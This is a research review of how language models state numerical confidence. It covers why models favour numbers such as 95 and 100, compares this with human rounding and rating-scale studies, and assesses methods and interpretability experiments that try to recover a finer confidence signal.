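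Training on examples can quickly change a model's favoured numbers. Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 trivia questions, most of them labelled with a confidence of 5% or 95%. On 1,000 new questions, the model reported 5% for 494 and 95% for 498. Commercial models could have acquired their favoured numbers from a similar imbalance in the examples of confident answers they learned from, but their developers would have to publish those examples for anyone to check.

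### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most useful experiment would compare a model's stated confidence on the same scale before and after post-training. OLMo-2-7B is a good candidate because its training text, base model and tuned version are public. Both versions should rate the same answers in the same plain-text format, so that differences in accuracy or chat markers don't affect the comparison. Ansari's method would give the probability of every integer on the scale, including those the model never prints.

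If the base model already concentrates its probability on 90, 95 and 100, the preference comes from pre-training. Counts from the training text could then show whether the model favours these numbers because they are common overall or because people conventionally use them to state confidence. One count would cover all uses of the numbers from 0 to 100, and the other only those in phrases such as "95% sure". If the second count predicts the model's probabilities much better, convention is the likelier cause. If the base model spreads its probability widely and only the tuned version concentrates it, the preference comes from post-training, and checkpoints saved between post-training stages could show which stage is responsible.

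Replacing numbers with letters would test the role of number tokens. The 21 values of [0, 20] could become the letters A to U, with a key in the prompt and a different random assignment for each question. A model that is only overconfident should keep choosing whichever letter stands for 19 or 20. If the clustering comes from familiar numbers, it should weaken or move to familiar letters. The test would also need to check that the model can convert known percentages into letters, since a failure to use the key could look like a loss of clustering. Asking for numbers in words, such as "ninety-five" instead of "95", would be a simpler check on tokenization, because it changes the tokens but keeps the meaning.

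Testing frequency and convention directly would require changing the training text. Researchers could continue training two copies of a base model on the same text, except that in one copy's text they would replace "95%" with "93%" wherever someone states how sure they are. If that model then began to report 93 as its confidence, while its random numbers and essay grades stayed the same, convention would be the best explanation for the original preference.

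## Do people use rating scales in the same way?

If models learned to favour 95 from people, it matters what people mean when they choose it. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied rating scales for about a century, and they have found behaviours in people similar to several of those described so far. People's ratings shift when the numbers on a scale change, and people round the probabilities they state.

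### Ratings depend on the other items

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed an influential account of ratings, range-frequency theory, in 1965. In this theory, a judgement J of an item is a weighted average of its position in the range of items and its rank among them:

J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R = (item − smallest item) / (largest item − smallest item)

F = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

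The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and someone lifts objects of 50, 80, 90, 95 and 100 grams. For the 80-gram object, R is 30/50 = 0.6. It is the second lightest, so F is 1/4 = 0.25, and J is 0.425. On a scale from 1 to 7, that gives a rating of about 3.6. If the objects are 50, 55, 60, 80 and 100 grams instead, R is still 0.6, but F rises to 0.75, J to 0.675 and the rating to about 5.1. The same object now seems heavier because more of the others are lighter than it.

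"Range" here means the range of the things rated, not the range of the scale. In the theory, a person using a scale from l to u reports l + J(u − l), as in the rescaling hypothesis. Changing the endpoints should therefore leave normalized ratings unchanged.

The chance that an answer is correct doesn't depend on the other questions, whereas whether a weight is heavy depends on what it is compared with. A person rating a long series of answers may still compare them, and the rank term in the formula then spreads the ratings out. The prompts of Dai and Wang each contained a single question, which might be one reason the models' reports bunch together, since they had no other answers to compare. One could test this by putting twenty questions in one prompt, keeping one the same and varying how hard the other nineteen are.

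### The same labels with different numbers

Changing only the numbers on a scale can change people's ratings a lot. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues (1991) describe a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-step ladder, from "not at all successful" at the bottom to "extremely successful" at the top. The steps were numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to 5 for the others.

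| | 0 to 10 | −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the midpoint or lower | 34% | 13% |
| Chose the midpoint | 20% | 9% |
| Chose one of the top three steps | 29% | 53% |
| Average, with both scales coded 0 to 10 | 6.4 | 7.3 |

If people rescaled their answers exactly, the two columns would differ only by chance. The answers mostly moved up rather than closer together. The published percentages imply standard deviations of about 1.8 and 1.6, although the paper reports 1.03 and 0.56.

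In a second experiment, 101 students rated either themselves or their parents, and the numbers shifted both kinds of rating about equally. The shift therefore probably doesn't come from people's dislike of giving themselves a negative score. Schwarz and colleagues think the numbers changed what the labels meant. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0 and outright failure next to a −5.

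A third experiment found the same effect in people who read someone else's ratings. Students saw a man's rating of his satisfaction with his health and estimated how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They estimated an average of 1.0 visits when he had chosen 1 on the scale from 0 to 10, and 2.2 when he had chosen −4, the same step on the other scale. Only 22 students took part, but the difference was statistically significant, as it was for a similar question about failed exams.

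Dai and Wang kept the wording of the endpoints constant so that any difference between scales would come from the numbers. But if models are like people, the same words can mean different things next to different numbers. A model might treat "no confidence at all" as milder next to 60 than next to 0, and fail to rescale for that reason. A confidence scale from −50 to 50 would directly test whether models share the human effect.

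### People round probabilities too

The Health and Retirement Study, a large American survey, asks people for the percent chance of future events, such as living to a certain age. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found strong evidence of rounding in the answers. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations in the Health and Retirement Study* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022) tracked this rounding from 2002 to 2014 and found that each person's way of rounding was quite stable. People also reported 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5.

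Giustinelli and colleagues infer how coarsely each person rounds, then replace each answer with an interval that should contain the person's real belief. If someone answers only in multiples of ten, for example, a 70 could stand for anything from 65 to 75.

About half of the respondents gave more precise answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. Most of the models' confidence reports are near the top of the scale, where many people would switch to numbers such as 97 or 99, but around nine in ten are still multiples of five.

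People also say 50 more often than rounding can explain. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) found a spike of answers at 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The spike vanished when people saw a scale with the possible answers marked on it. Without one, some people apparently used 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as in having no idea. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) later surveyed 1,020 people and asked whether their number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who gave 50 were more likely than others to say that they didn't know.

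In the largest of these experiments on answer formats, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018, *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*) asked 5,366 Dutch adults for the probability of 18 events, most of them related to health. One group typed a percentage, and another clicked on a line from 0% to 100%. After rounding to whole numbers, 0, 50 and 100 made up 32% of the typed answers and 15% of the clicks. People with weaker number skills gave these three answers 8 percentage points more often than others when typing, but hardly more often when clicking.

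The answers were informative in both formats. People who gave a higher chance of dying tended to be older and to have more health problems, and people's stated chance of catching flu was related to whether they got a flu shot in the following months. The correlations were about equally strong, and where they differed, they were slightly stronger for the line, so the extra variety in its answers was not just noise.

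### What follows from human rounding

People can hold graded beliefs and still report them in a few round numbers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman cite evidence from the Health and Retirement Study, where people's estimates of their own chances of survival are close to official life tables on average and predict who survives. So repeated reports of 95 do not alone show that a model has no self-assessment.

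This does not show that models hold graded beliefs. The evidence that people hold them comes from their health, behaviour and survival, not from the rounding. The same claim about models would need independent evidence of the same kind.

Simple rounding also loses very little information. If someone whose beliefs were spread evenly from 0 to 100 rounded each one to the nearest ten, the rounded numbers would correlate at 0.995 with the exact ones. Rounding can explain why a model reports 95 rather than 94, but not 95 rather than 70. If Gemma 4 31B was only rounding to the nearest five when it rated nearly every MMLU-Pro answer 100, its unrounded estimates for those answers must have been at least 97.5, yet more than half of its answers were wrong. Either the model was extremely overconfident or its 100s were not rounded estimates.

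The human habit of saying "fifty-fifty" is a closer parallel, because people use the number as a stock phrase rather than an estimate. A model's 95 could be a stock phrase too, which would fit Ghosh and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5 models often passed on questions where they had reported 90 or more. A stock 95 would mislead readers more seriously, though, because they would take it to mean that the model knew the answer, whereas a person who says "fifty-fifty" is admitting that they don't know.

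A new format can also remove a stock answer without revealing a belief. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) studied where the excess 50s go when people answer on a numbered scale. According to Bruine de Bruin and Carman, the results suggest that people who would otherwise say 50 choose numbers from anywhere between 0 and 100. That is what one would expect if they have no idea. More varied confidence reports from a model would likewise mean little unless they were related to whether its answers were right.

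### How many categories suit people?

Dai and Wang hold that five to seven categories suit people best, compared with 21 for models. They cite two studies for the range for people, but neither study gives that range.

Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, recommend four to seven categories and find little gain beyond seven. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, prefer seven, nine or ten, and think the popularity of five-point scales is less justified. They had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 categories and on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives some of the results.

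| Categories | Agreement with own ratings 1–3 weeks later | Correlation with overall rating | Separation of high and low raters (t) | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 16.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 20.8 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 23.7 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 22.3 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 23.0 | 73.1 |
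| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 23.4 | 79.3 |

The 101-point scale did about as well as any in the third and fourth columns, but people's ratings were less consistent when they repeated them, and they found the scale harder and slower to use. The correlations in the third column don't differ significantly, and the overall rating was itself a number from 0 to 100, which may have favoured the 101-point scale. No scale in this experiment had between 12 and 100 categories, so the results can't show whether people would do better or worse with 21.

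A scale can also offer more categories than respondents use. GPT-5.2's reports on [0, 20] were about as varied as if it had chosen evenly among seven values, which is well within the number of categories recommended for people.

More importantly, the two literatures measure different qualities. Nobody knows the correct rating of a restaurant, so Preston and Colman judged a scale by whether people's ratings were consistent over time and matched their overall opinion. They also added up five ratings per person, which averages out some of the coarseness of a short scale. Dai and Wang used single reports and measured how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. A scale could do well on one measure and poorly on the other. We would learn little from testing a model's consistency over time at temperature 0, since it should repeat its answer to an identical prompt almost every time.

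The existing studies don't establish that the best number of categories differs between people and models. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to give them the same questions and confidence scales, and calculate the same measure, such as AUROC, for both.

Dai and Wang also say that human anchoring "replicates" in models because both show clustering driven by the boundaries of the scale. But the classic anchoring experiment (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) measured how far an irrelevant number moved people's estimates, not whether the estimates clustered. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel that always stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 after a 10 and 45 after a 65, so a 55-point difference in the anchor moved the median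 by 20 points, an anchoring index of 0.36. Unlike the wheel's number, the endpoints of a confidence scale are relevant to the answer, so Schwarz's ladder is a much better human comparison for a change of endpoints.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The clearest difference between people and models may be in answers outside the scale. Dai and Wang also asked models for a confidence on the range [3, 38], and up to 21% of a model's reports were out of bounds. A few of these could be ordinary rounding. Dai and Wang counted a report as a violation if it missed the range by more than 5% of its width, so rounding 38 to 40 would just count as one. But a report of 95 can't be a rounded version of any permitted answer, so people's habit of rounding doesn't justify it.

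We can't tell from the human studies how often people would make the same mistake of answering outside the scale. Schwarz's respondents chose a step on a printed ladder, most of Preston and Colman's scales had numbers to circle, and the Dutch respondents who clicked on a line couldn't leave it. Those who typed a number used the familiar scale from 0 to 100, so they had no unusual endpoints to overlook. We would need an experiment in which people type their confidence on [3, 38], with the same instructions as the models and no list of options.

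Survey results also combine thousands of people, whereas all of a model's reports come from a single respondent. One person can repeat the same answers much more than a population does. In the Dutch survey, people who used 0, 50 or 100 on some questions tended to use them on others too. The right comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported 100 on 68% of questions, is therefore one person answering thousands of questions. The published averages don't show how often the most repetitive people give the same answer.

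## Can a finer confidence signal be recovered?

If a model has a fine-grained estimate of its chance of being right and loses the detail only when it writes 90 or 95, another method should recover it. Researchers have tried averaging over all the numbers a model might have written, asking it to compare two answers instead of rating one, and training it to report its confidence differently.

A finer confidence signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones that used to share the same number. More distinct values alone mean little, as with people's survey answers.

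### Averaging over the numbers a model might have written

When a model prints 95, it has usually given some probability to 90, 85 and other numbers too. Merdjanovska and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate an average, one digit at a time:

score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d), with d running from 0 to 9.

The two answers below would both get a printed confidence of 95, but their scores differ by 10 points. The probability of each digit is in brackets.

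| | Tens digit | Units digit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 (0.90), 8 (0.10) | 5 (0.80), 0 (0.20) | 89 + 4 = 93 |
| Answer B | 9 (0.55), 7 (0.30), 6 (0.15) | 5 (0.70), 0 (0.30) | 79.5 + 3.5 = 83 |

The formula treats the two digits as independent, although the units digit depends on the tens digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this because an ordinary interface gives probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit that the model wrote. The error is small because the units digit adds at most 9 points.

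Reports of 100 are a bigger problem because they begin with a 1, which the formula would count as ten. If a model were equally likely to write 95 or 100, the correct average would be 97.5, but the formula would give 55 when the model wrote 95. Qwen3-32B never reported 100 on the film reviews, so this may not have mattered there. It would matter for Qwen3-30B, which reported 100 on more than half of Dai and Wang's questions. Ansari's method, which calculates the probability of each whole number, avoids both problems.

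Merdjanovska did the work during an internship at Amazon, and the study appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. In it, Qwen3-32B sorted 872 film reviews into positive and negative, 2,210 reviews into five grades, 6,000 questions into ten topics, and 8,604 search-product pairs into four levels of relevance.

The main measure was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC), which is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. The curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a growing share is rejected, starting with the lowest confidence. The table shows averages over the four datasets, with cost relative to an answer without a confidence report.

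| Source of confidence | AUARC | AUROC | ECE | Share of reports on five values | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed number | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Average over digits | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Average of four sampled numbers | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Number for the better of two guesses | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 93% | 2.3 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0% | 1.0 |

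Averaging over digits raised AUARC by 2.3 points without additional compute, and increased the number of distinct confidence values per dataset from 8–12 to 630–2,227. The token probability of the answer had a lower AUROC than the printed number, but Kim and Kang list earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about which is better.

### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties?

AUROC rose by only 0.9 points and calibration error hardly changed. AUARC may have risen more because of how it handles ties. A threshold can't split answers with the same confidence, so Merdjanovska and colleagues keep the curve flat until the whole tied group is rejected. This fairly reflects what a user can do with a threshold alone, but it also means that a method can gain AUARC just by breaking ties, even at random.

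In their example with film reviews, one threshold on the printed numbers rejected 205 answers and left an accuracy of 97.9%. The next possible threshold rejected 345 and left 98.7%. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy therefore had to reject 39.7% of the answers using the printed numbers, but only 28.1% using the average over digits.

The published figures imply 14 errors among the 667 answers left at the lower threshold and 7 among the 527 left at the higher one, so the 140 tied answers between them must have contained 7 errors. Rejecting about 22 of the tied answers at random would raise the average accuracy to 98%, with 26% of all answers rejected in total. Random rejection is therefore slightly better than the average over digits, so the digit probabilities did no better than chance in this example, but seven errors are too few to generalize from.

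Random tie-breaking can't explain the rise in AUROC, because standard AUROC already gives half credit for ties. The average over digits may therefore contain some extra information, but the evidence supports only a small amount. The method with the best AUROC in the table puts 93% of its reports on five values, so using few values and ranking answers badly are partly separate problems.

The average could still be useful for studying scales, because it would show changes in probability that don't change the printed number. Merdjanovska and colleagues tried a scale from 0 to 9, but only with printed numbers. Qwen3-32B used seven values on the film reviews, mostly 8 and 9. Its AUARC over the four datasets was 0.716, almost the same as on the ordinary scale.

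### Comparing two answers instead of rating one

A model can't fall back on a preferred number if it is asked to compare its answers instead of giving a number. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed models two questions with the models' own answers and asked which one they were more confident they had answered correctly. They paired each question with up to 15 randomly chosen others and turned the choices into confidence scores using methods for ranking players in competitive games.

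In the Bradley-Terry method, for example, every question i has a score s_i, and the probability that it wins against question j is

P(i wins) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A question with a score of 3 should therefore win 75% of its comparisons against a question with a score of 1. A fitting program estimates the scores that best explain all the choices, including contradictory ones.

The experiment covered five models and 14 multiple-choice datasets, with 250 questions from each. Shrivastava and colleagues measured the average accuracy after rejecting the least confident answers, much as AUARC does. But they broke ties at random, so ties alone did not lower the clustered ratings' score. The table gives the gains from comparisons in percentage points.

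| Model | Gain over one rating | Gain over 15 sampled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.7 |

This is better evidence of a finer signal than the average over digits is, although about half of the gain over a single rating also came from sampling more ratings, and much of the rest came from Llama. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and gains could differ for newer ones.

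GPT-4o had to see its answers for the comparisons to improve on a single rating. When it judged which question was harder without seeing them, its score fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% for a single rating. Asking it to reason about the comparison first lowered the score slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%.

Comparisons rank answers but don't measure how likely each one is to be right. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the final scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) does the same on a scale from 0 to 100 for programming models. Even if a model got every question right, one of its answers would still get a confidence of 0. Turning the scores into probabilities requires a set of questions with known answers.

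### Does training carry over from ratings to comparisons?

If ratings and comparisons draw on the same internal estimate, training a model on one might improve the other. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled ten answers to each training question and measured agreement by how often the most common answer came up. The target rating was the average accuracy on questions with that level of agreement, and the target choice in a comparison was the question with higher agreement.

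On new questions from the training datasets, the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, from 0.53 to 0.76 on GSM8K and from 0.75 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. Calibration error fell from 0.41–0.75 to 0.04–0.08. The initial errors look worse than they would in ordinary use because the researchers had removed many questions on which the model always gave the same answer, which left a harder set. Their AUROC formula also gives no credit for ties, so if they applied it as written, some of the AUROC gain could come from having fewer ties.

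The next table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results on three datasets not used in training. The rating columns give AUROC, and the comparison columns give the share of pairs in which the model picked the question with higher agreement. Chance is 0.5 for both.

| Training | Rating, TruthfulQA | Rating, MetaMedQA | Rating, LegalBench | Comparing, TruthfulQA | Comparing, MetaMedQA | Comparing, LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
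| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Ratings | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Training a model on ratings didn't improve its comparisons, or the reverse, with one clear exception. When the researchers scored comparisons by how often the model picked the question it got right, instead of how often it picked the one with higher agreement, training on ratings raised the score on MetaMedQA, a set of medical questions, from 0.66 to 0.74. Training on both tasks gave the best ratings for both models, but for Llama it didn't improve comparisons more than training on comparisons alone did.

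Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns rating and comparing as separate routines rather than as two uses of one signal. The results also fit a model that has a single estimate and learns only how to turn it into a particular kind of output, such as a number or a choice between Q1 and Q2. Learning to produce one kind of output would not carry over to the other, even if both used the same estimate.

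*ConfTuner* found better transfer between numbers and words. It trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to report percentages, then asked them for high, medium or low confidence instead. The figures are AUROCs averaged over five datasets.

| Model | Numbers, before | Numbers, after | Words, before | Words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
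| Ministral-8B | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Most of the improvement remained when the models expressed confidence in words, so the training must have done more than change the probabilities of particular number tokens. But it may not have improved the models' knowledge of themselves. When the researchers trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o's own ratings. A model can evidently learn to recognize questions that are hard for language models in general.

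### More values, or new favourites?

The labels used in training largely determine which numbers a model uses afterwards. Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B shows this most clearly. Cacioli preregistered a plan to sample ten of the model's answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and train it to report a confidence based on how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan left out the 893 questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching it wrong answers.

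That step removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and 98.4% of reports were at the ceiling. Under the preregistered rules, the study should have stopped there.

Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, which was not planned, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Shuffling the labels among the questions gave only 0.501, so the model had learned from the labels and not just from the format. But this model, as mentioned earlier, reported almost only 5% and 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and on 77.1% of those it rated 95%. In the training set, 84.6% of questions had either no correct samples or ten, and the model reduced the levels in between to these two extremes.

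The attempt to recover a finer signal thus left the model with two preferred numbers instead of one, and these were more informative. Accuracy also stayed about 7.5 points below the original model's, so the AUROCs before and after training are computed on somewhat different answers.

Cacioli's labels are based on the number of correct samples, so computing them requires the answer key. Cacioli describes them as the model's self-consistency, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent and still gets a label of 5%. Because the ten-sample signal can't be computed without the answers, its reported AUROC of 0.999 is a poor benchmark for what the model could report. A fairer comparison is the uncertainty in the first token of the model's reply, which had an AUROC of 0.701 without any training. Internal activations may contain more information, since *How do LLMs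 Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that they explain differences in stated confidence that token probabilities don't.

Steyvers and colleagues avoided the two-value outcome by balancing the levels of agreement in their training data and adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each target. The models' ratings clustered at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 before training and varied more afterwards. Some of this variety must come from the models imitating the noise, because ten samples can produce only 11 levels of agreement, so the rise in AUROC is better evidence of a finer confidence signal than the number of distinct values.

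In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to add one of nine hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", according to how well their sampled answers agreed. On a score where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to agreement and 1 means a perfect match, OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on questions about less well-known facts. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty gave only 0.58. But a model that used only "impossible" and "certain", always choosing whichever was closer to the level of agreement, would score about 0.75, so 0.78 doesn't show the trained model can use all nine hedges well. Eikema and colleagues report that the method also works with numbers.

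Reinforcement learning can leave a narrow range of values in place, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where rewards for calibration lowered Qwen3-8B's AUROC.

*ConfTuner* uses a similar penalty but calculates it over every number at once:

penalty = Σ q_i × (y − i/N)²,

where q_i is the probability of reporting i on a scale from 0 to N, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the lowest penalty comes from putting all the probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right. If training reached this point, averaging over digits would add nothing, because the printed number would already contain the information.

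The penalty doesn't guarantee that training will reach that result. Its push on the raw score of number i is q_i × (penalty − (y − i/N)²), which has the same form as the push in Wang and colleagues' analysis and is also tiny for numbers the model almost never reports. However, *ConfTuner* includes these numbers in every training step, whereas reinforcement learning gets feedback on a number only when the model reports it. This may help explain why AUROC rose in one study and fell in the other, but the studies also used different models and data.

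In their main experiments, Steyvers and colleagues, Cacioli and *ConfTuner* used familiar numerical scales, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. *ConfTuner*'s switch to words changed the format but didn't require the model to work with new endpoints. Cacioli's two-value model would be ideal for testing new endpoints. On a scale from 60 to 100, its 5s should become 62 and its 95s should become 98. If it still printed 5 and 95, it would have learned two useful labels for its answers without learning what the numbers mean on a scale.

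## Does a self-assessment lie behind the number?

A model reporting its confidence might first form an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, then turn that estimate into a number. Either step can fail. The model could have no estimate and write 95 out of habit, or it could have a good estimate but write 95 for everything from 80 to 100.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for the match between the confidence a model expresses and its intrinsic confidence. If a model's internal estimate is 90% and it reports 90, the report is faithful, even if the model is right only 60% of the time. A simple average of this match can overrate a model that always expresses the same confidence. If its intrinsic confidence is nearly always high, "almost certain" will fit most of its answers.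 The paper's measure therefore sorts answers by intrinsic confidence before averaging.

Ratings alone can't separate the two steps. Researchers with access to a model's activations (the values it computes at each layer for each token) can change them and see how this affects the rating.

### Confidence forms before the model reads the request

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a team at Google DeepMind showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its earlier answer. The prompt continued with a line break, an instruction to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The team wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence at that colon or has already done so at the line break.

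A language model processes text from left to right, so at the line break it has read the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If confidence information is already present at that point, the model can't have produced it in response to the request.

In the first test, which used steering, the team averaged the model's activations over 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and over 25 rated "No chance", then subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference was not simply between right and wrong. Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. At the final colon, steering worked best at layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the information reaches the colon later. Steering at the token just after the line break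 had no effect.

In the patching test, the team hid the answer from the model by replacing each answer token with an average from other trials. Confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

The activations at the line break might represent the content of the answer rather than the model's confidence in it. To check this, the team moved line-break activations from one question to another. Replacing a high-rated question's activations with those from a low-rated one lowered its rating, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from another high-rated question had much less effect. The reverse swap raised low ratings.

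Finally, the team blocked the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In most of these tests, the team used the ten phrases, but in some it used a very short prompt to ask for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Prompt | What the team blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases | The final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
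| Phrases | All later text reading the line break | 20% |
| Phrases | All later text reading the last answer token | 50% |
| Phrases | The same, except that the line break could still read it | 20% |
| Digit 0–9 | The final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Digit 0–9 | The final colon reading the line break | about 21% |
| Digit 0–9 | The line break reading the answer | about 20% |

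Blocking an irrelevant position also changed about 10% of ratings, so the model doesn't seem to need direct access to the question or answer at the final colon. The team concludes that the model stores its confidence at the line break and retrieves it later.

The line break is probably not the only position that carries information about the answer to the rating. When no later token could attend to it, four out of five ratings stayed the same. Clustering may account for some of these, since a weaker signal can still produce the most common rating. But the phrase prompt also has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, and these can attend to the answer directly.

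The team also describes the confidence as forming while the model generates its answer. In these tests, however, the model read an answer it had written in an earlier run, under a prompt that began with the confidence instructions. The results show that the model evaluates an answer as it reads it, without being asked to. They don't quite show that it also does this while writing a reply to a question that comes without those instructions.

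### Do the results hold for numbers?

Most of these tests used phrases, but the team repeated four of them with an ordinary prompt for an integer from 0 to 100: steering, patching, swapping, and replacing activations with an average. As before, the line break mattered, the next token did not, and the colon had its effect at later layers. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the phrases did, with an AUROC of 0.73 for numbers and 0.71 for phrases.

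For the 0–100 prompt, two of the three measures used only the first digit the model wrote, and the third used the change in the whole number. The first two can't detect a change from 95 to 90 or distinguish 100 from 10. So the internal signal clearly affects whether a model reports something like 90 or 40, but the experiment provides little evidence about why it writes 95 rather than 93.

Miao and Ungar also steered numerical ratings in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. On maths problems, they could move Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65 down to 23 or up to 99, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 45 down to 18 or up to 86. Intermediate amounts of steering gave intermediate averages. But a smooth change in the average doesn't mean that individual reports pass through the values in between, because a model that writes 60 half the time and 100 the other half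 also averages 80.

### The stored signal is more than token probability

The simplest explanation of stated confidence is that the model bases it on the probabilities of its answer tokens. The DeepMind team tested this by predicting the phrase ratings from six summaries of those probabilities, such as the average and the minimum. The six summaries together explained 10% of the variation in ratings. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The team did not report this analysis for the numerical prompt.

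Another result supports the same conclusion. The activations just before the answer determine its first token, so they contain the evidence behind the model's choice, but steering, patching or averaging them did not affect the rating. Neuroscientists distinguish first-order confidence, which is based on the evidence that drove a decision, from second-order confidence, which comes from evaluating the decision afterwards. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* argues that the model's ratings are second-order.

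The 10% may depend on how the DeepMind team measured token probability. Kim and Kang showed that this probability varies with the text before the answer, and the DeepMind team took it from the run in which the model first wrote its answers. Probabilities measured in another context might explain more or less of the ratings.

More importantly, the extra 38% is variation in the ratings, not in whether the answers were right. If a model gave higher ratings to answers about sport for no good reason, its activations would also predict variation in its ratings that token probability doesn't. In this experiment, average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75, so the stored signal didn't give the ratings an advantage, whatever else it contains.

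### Standing by an answer and being right

Dharshan Kumaran, the first author of that study, later examined what the extra part might be. In the single-author paper that tested Gemma 4 31B on MMLU-Pro, Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence in a separate prompt. A third prompt then asked them to choose between showing the answer to a user and abstaining. The rating prompt did not mention this choice.

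AUROC can measure how well a rating predicts either correctness or this decision. For the decision, it is the chance that an answer the model stands by has a higher rating than one it withholds.

Kumaran compared the ratings with calibrated token probability. The calibration divides the raw scores of the answer options by a constant, chosen on separate questions, before converting them to probabilities. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA the constant was 4.1. With that constant, an option whose raw score is 8.2 higher than that of the only other option would get a probability of 88% instead of 99.97%.

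The table gives the results for numerical ratings on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA.

| Model | Stated number: correct | Stated number: stands by it | Token probability: correct | Token probability: stands by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
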